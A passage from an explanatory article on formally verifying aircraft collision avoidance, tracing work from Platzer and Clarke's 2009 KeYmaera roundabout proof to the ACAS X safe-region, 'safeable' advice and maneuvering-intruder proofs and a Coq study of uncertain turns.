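Two proofs took most of that time. The proof that aircraft stay separated during the entry was the longest, at 140.1 seconds and 512 steps. It was also the only one in which KeYmaera needed manual help, which Platzer and Clarke describe as simple. The proof that a suitable anchor point exists took 104.5 seconds but only 16 steps, so a few very hard arithmetic problems must have taken nearly all of that time. None of the other nine proofs took much more than 10 seconds.

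These times don't include the work of making the problems small enough. Platzer and Clarke divided the maneuver into phases by hand and simplified the arithmetic in four of the 11 proofs, for instance by using symmetry. For the entry curve, they placed the center at the origin, had the aircraft arrive from the left and chose units in which its speed is 1. The proof remains general because moving or rotating the map or changing the units doesn't affect whether the maneuver works. They could not also fix the turn rate, because that would have fixed r and limited the proof to one size of circle.

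The table has no row for the whole maneuver. KeYmaera checked the parts, and Platzer and Clarke combined them by hand in a short argument. That argument includes the faulty principle about exit paths, a kind of mistake that a machine-checked proof of the complete maneuver would have exposed.

The runs with up to five aircraft also cover only the instant-entry version. If every pair in a flyable roundabout had to pass the agreement test, four aircraft could not begin, because at least two would be approaching the center at an angle of 90 degrees or less to each other. Three could begin only if they were spaced almost evenly around the center. At exactly 120 degrees apart, with p = 5 miles, their circle would need a radius of about 186 miles.

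## From the roundabout to ACAS X

Platzer and Clarke state that their 2009 proof assumes all aircraft fly level at the same speed, and begin and end the maneuver together on symmetric paths. It also assumes that nothing disturbs their flight and that no other aircraft arrives while they circle. Researchers have since removed several of these assumptions, mainly by choosing a different maneuver. Platzer also later helped verify ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. It tells pilots to climb or descend, but never to turn.

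### Any number of aircraft

A dL model has a fixed list of variables, so KeYmaera needed a new proof for each additional aircraft. Around 2010 Platzer extended the logic to describe all aircraft at once. The extended logic writes the position of aircraft i as x(i) and describes the motion of every aircraft with the single equation "for all i, x(i)′ = d(i)". An aircraft enters during the run when its existence marker changes from 0 to 1.

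*Quantified Differential Temporal Dynamic Logic for Verifying Properties of Distributed Hybrid Systems* (Hou, 2012) added an operator □ meaning "at every moment". The formula [α]□φ means that φ is true throughout every run of α, whereas the formula in Platzer and Clarke's Theorem 1 covers only the end of each run. Hou used the logic to verify a collision avoidance maneuver during which new aircraft can appear.

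*Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013) replaces the shared circle with a disc of airspace that each aircraft reserves around itself. The disc has twice the radius of the smallest circle the aircraft can fly. When two discs come within p of each other, the discs stop moving, and each aircraft circles inside its own disc, to the left or the right. The proof shows that the discs stay at least p apart and that every aircraft stays inside its disc.

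With this design the aircraft don't have to agree on a center, match speeds or start together. They can also meet at any angle, which the flyable roundabout did not allow. Each new aircraft adds one disc, and the proof covers any number of aircraft as long as there is room for their discs.

The maneuver can take a lot of room. At 500 miles per hour and a maximum turn rate of one degree per second, each disc has a radius of about 16 miles, so with p = 5 miles two aircraft must start circling when they are 37 miles apart. Loos and colleagues also verified a version with smaller discs, intended for drones, which leaves less choice in how to fly the maneuver. Neither safety proof shows that a conflict ends, because aircraft that circle in their discs forever also stay apart. In both versions, the aircraft still fly level, each at a constant speed, without disturbances.

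### A system built by optimization

The designers of the roundabouts and the discs chose them partly because they could prove them safe. The FAA, by contrast, began ACAS X as a complete redesign of TCAS, to cope with more crowded airspace and unmanned aircraft. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied the version for ordinary crewed aircraft, which they expected to be in operation around 2020. Platzer co-wrote the paper, without Clarke. The FAA sponsored the work, and the team worked closely with the developers of ACAS X.

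ACAS X can give 16 pieces of vertical advice to a pilot threatened by another aircraft, the intruder. Examples are "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action. The developers had a computer calculate a score for each piece of advice in each situation, rather than writing rules for choosing among them. The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every possible action. Near-collisions lower the score a lot. Alerts also lower it slightly, because pilots who get too many may start to ignore them. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores for the nearest situations in its tables, interpolates between them and picks the advice with the best score.

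A near-collision here means the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The roundabout's 5-mile protected zone is more than 50 times as wide, so the two bodies of work prove quite different kinds of separation.

The ACAS X work involved Platzer and used dL and KeYmaera, as the 2009 work had, but it did not use the roundabout maneuver. The ACAS X papers do not present their method as a development of the roundabout proof. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier paper from the same year by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, cites Platzer and Clarke only as related work, in a group of "safe-by-design" systems that it distinguishes from its own subject.

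### Safe regions for vertical advice

No one could prove that ACAS X always prevents a near-collision, because no advice helps if two aircraft are already too close. The tables also had too many entries to prove each one separately. Jeannin and colleagues therefore calculated, for each piece of advice, the situations in which following it is certain to work. They proved the result once in KeYmaera and then compared it with the tables.

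The calculation assumes that the pilot responds to most advice within 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, the figures are 3 seconds and g/3. The calculation also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

Suppose ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at a rate of at least u, the current vertical speed v is lower than u, and the pilot responds at once with acceleration a = g/4. The height gained after time t, measured relative to the intruder's own vertical motion, is

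h(t) = vt + at²/2  until t = (u − v)/a,

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a)  afterwards.

This is the least a pilot can do and still comply, so every other permitted flight path is at or above it. The advice is therefore safe if, at every moment, the intruder is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this lowest path. The situations that meet this condition form the safe region for the advice. If the pilot responds late, the path begins with a period in which the pilot may accelerate the wrong way.

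The formulas apply to the head-on encounter used earlier for the roundabout, in which both aircraft fly level at the same altitude at 500 miles per hour. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the pilot responds at once, the aircraft gains the necessary 100 feet in 5.6 seconds, and the advice is safe when the aircraft are at least 1.6 miles apart. If the pilot first spends 3 seconds accelerating downward at g/3, gaining the 100 feet takes 17 seconds, and the aircraft must be at least 4.8 miles apart. The flyable roundabout, with its cautious estimate and 5-mile protected zone, needed 48.8 miles.

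The team wrote a hybrid program that repeats three steps. First, ACAS X keeps its current advice or issues new advice whose safe region contains the intruder. Next, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advice. Then both aircraft fly for any length of time. The team used KeYmaera to prove that no run ends in a near-collision. Because a run can end at any moment, this result covers the whole flight, as did the proof for the instant-entry roundabout.

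The condition "at every moment" suits a proof but is awkward to evaluate billions of times. The team therefore worked out each region's boundary by hand, as a set of parabolas and straight lines, and used KeYmaera to prove that the boundaries match the original condition. All the quantities remain symbols, as p did in the roundabout proof, so the same regions can be used for a new version of ACAS X or a different assumption about pilots.

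This simplicity depends on assuming that neither aircraft turns. If both fly straight, one moves along a straight line as seen from the other, and the three-dimensional encounter reduces to a problem in a vertical plane. Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But the ACAS X proof does not cover curved flight, which was the main achievement of the 2009 proof. Both 2015 papers leave turns to future work.

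### What the comparison found

The tables divide encounters into a grid of 648,591,384,375 situations. Each situation pairs one of 698,819 combinations of horizontal distance, relative speed and direction with one of 928,125 combinations of altitude difference, vertical speeds and previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice for every situation.

| Pilot's response | Safe or unresolvable | Counterexamples |
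|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| Immediate | 633.0 billion (97.6%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

A counterexample in this table is a situation in which the advice given fails the safety condition but some other available advice meets it. In an unresolvable situation, no advice meets it. The share of safe entries must be lower than 97.7%, because that figure also includes unresolvable entries, which the paper doesn't count separately. Jeannin and colleagues did count them separately in the earlier and much smaller comparison. Of 4,461,600 head-on situations, 32,782 were counterexamples and 11,524 were unresolvable.

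The percentages also do not measure how often ACAS X would fail in service. The grid is finest where the aircraft are close in altitude, so dangerous situations make up more of the table than they do of real flying. The check also covers only the grid points. ACAS X interpolates between them, and it can choose advice that does not have the best score at any of the surrounding points. So although the safe regions are proved, the comparison is only a very thorough test of the tables.

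In one of the counterexamples, the advice creates the danger. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. Without advice, they would swap altitudes well before meeting and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and only 67 feet of altitude separate the two when they meet 22 seconds after the advice. The main cause was a poor estimate in the tables of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers were already improving that part of the system when the paper appeared.

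Jeannin and colleagues were also discussing with the developers how to use the safe regions in ACAS X. The optimization could give a prohibitive score to advice outside its safe region, a separate component could replace such advice in flight, or ACAS X could adjust its scores as it already does near the ground. Any of these changes would add some of the safe-by-design approach to ACAS X, which was not originally developed that way.

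### Advice that can be corrected later

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms. The proof assumes the pilot might follow each piece of advice forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second. It often starts with mild advice, such as "do not climb", and gives a stronger instruction only if the danger grows.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker requirement in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). Advice is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe. To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take before the pilot responds to the later advice. If the first advice was to climb, they check whether the strongest climb from the lowest path, or the strongest descent from the highest, would prevent a near-collision. If either would, the first advice is acceptable. They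 used KeYmaera X to prove that advice meeting this condition prevents near-collisions.

The team repeated the comparison with 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. They found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples under the old requirement, although this count covered only situations in which ACAS X had not yet given advice. They found between 32 and 899 million under the new requirement.

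The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention, because later advice may come too late to help. In one, the aircraft with ACAS X is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. They are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The fastest descent ACAS X can request, 2,500 feet per minute, isn't enough to escape, and by the time the pilot could respond to a reversal, it would be too late to climb. An initial instruction to climb would have worked. Even so, some counterexamples may be harmless, because the team proved that its conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

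### An intruder that maneuvers

In all these models the intruder holds its course while the other pilot reacts. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lets the intruder make its own decisions. Real intruders don't try to collide, but a confused pilot may do the wrong thing, or two pilots may choose conflicting avoidance maneuvers. The paper therefore treats the encounter as a game between two players and uses an extension of dL in which one can prove that one player has a winning strategy.

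Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c in either direction and change its acceleration at any time. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot cannot wait to see what the intruder does. The winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c, where a is enough against an intruder that does not accelerate vertically. The relative acceleration is then always at least a, so the same safe region applies. If a and c are both g/4, for example, the pilot needs g/2. The proof requires that the pilot's aircraft can accelerate this much, so it excludes intruders for which c is too large.

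This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones in one respect. The 2015 proof covers every way of complying with the advice, whereas the game proof shows only that the pilot has at least one way to stay safe, and the pilot must fly it.

Cleaveland and colleagues also let the intruder maneuver horizontally, but they model a turn only by its effect on the speed at which the aircraft approach each other, which the intruder can vary up to a maximum. The model contains no curved path, and the intruder cannot turn around and chase the other aircraft. Each piece of advice must also be safe without later correction. The proof for advice that can be corrected later lets the intruder maneuver only vertically, and still needed a script of 2,782 steps.

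The same paper describes attempts to replace the large score table with a neural network, which needs less storage and runs faster. Researchers have applied automatic solvers to such networks, but those solvers work with regions bounded by straight lines and cannot handle continuous motion directly. The safe regions for ACAS X are partly bounded by parabolas, which limits what the solvers can establish.

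### Uncertain turns

*Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) returned to turning maneuvers. Kouskoulas had worked on the ACAS X studies, and the FAA's TCAS office partly funded the research. But Platzer was not an author, and the proofs use Coq, a general-purpose proof assistant. The paper describes the 2009 roundabout as closely related work that did not combine turns with climbs and descents.

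Kouskoulas and colleagues consider two vehicles that each turn along an arc and then go straight, without coordinating. The tightness of each turn, the point where it ends and the vehicle's changing speed are known in advance only to within a range. From these ranges, they calculate the earliest and latest time at which each vehicle could reach a given point. A collision is possible there only if the two time intervals overlap. Repeating the calculation over the whole area where the paths might cross gives the period when the aircraft could be too close horizontally. Vertical advice has to keep them apart only during that period.

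This work removes the 2009 assumptions of equal speeds and coordinated, symmetric paths. However, it covers only two vehicles, and it determines when they are at risk instead of prescribing a maneuver that keeps them apart. The Coq library has about 40,000 lines and includes a proof of the timing at each point. The last step, extending the result from individual points to a whole area, still relies partly on informal geometric arguments. The team has also experimented with position errors, which could represent faulty sensors or unexpected changes of path, but has not yet proved that part correct.
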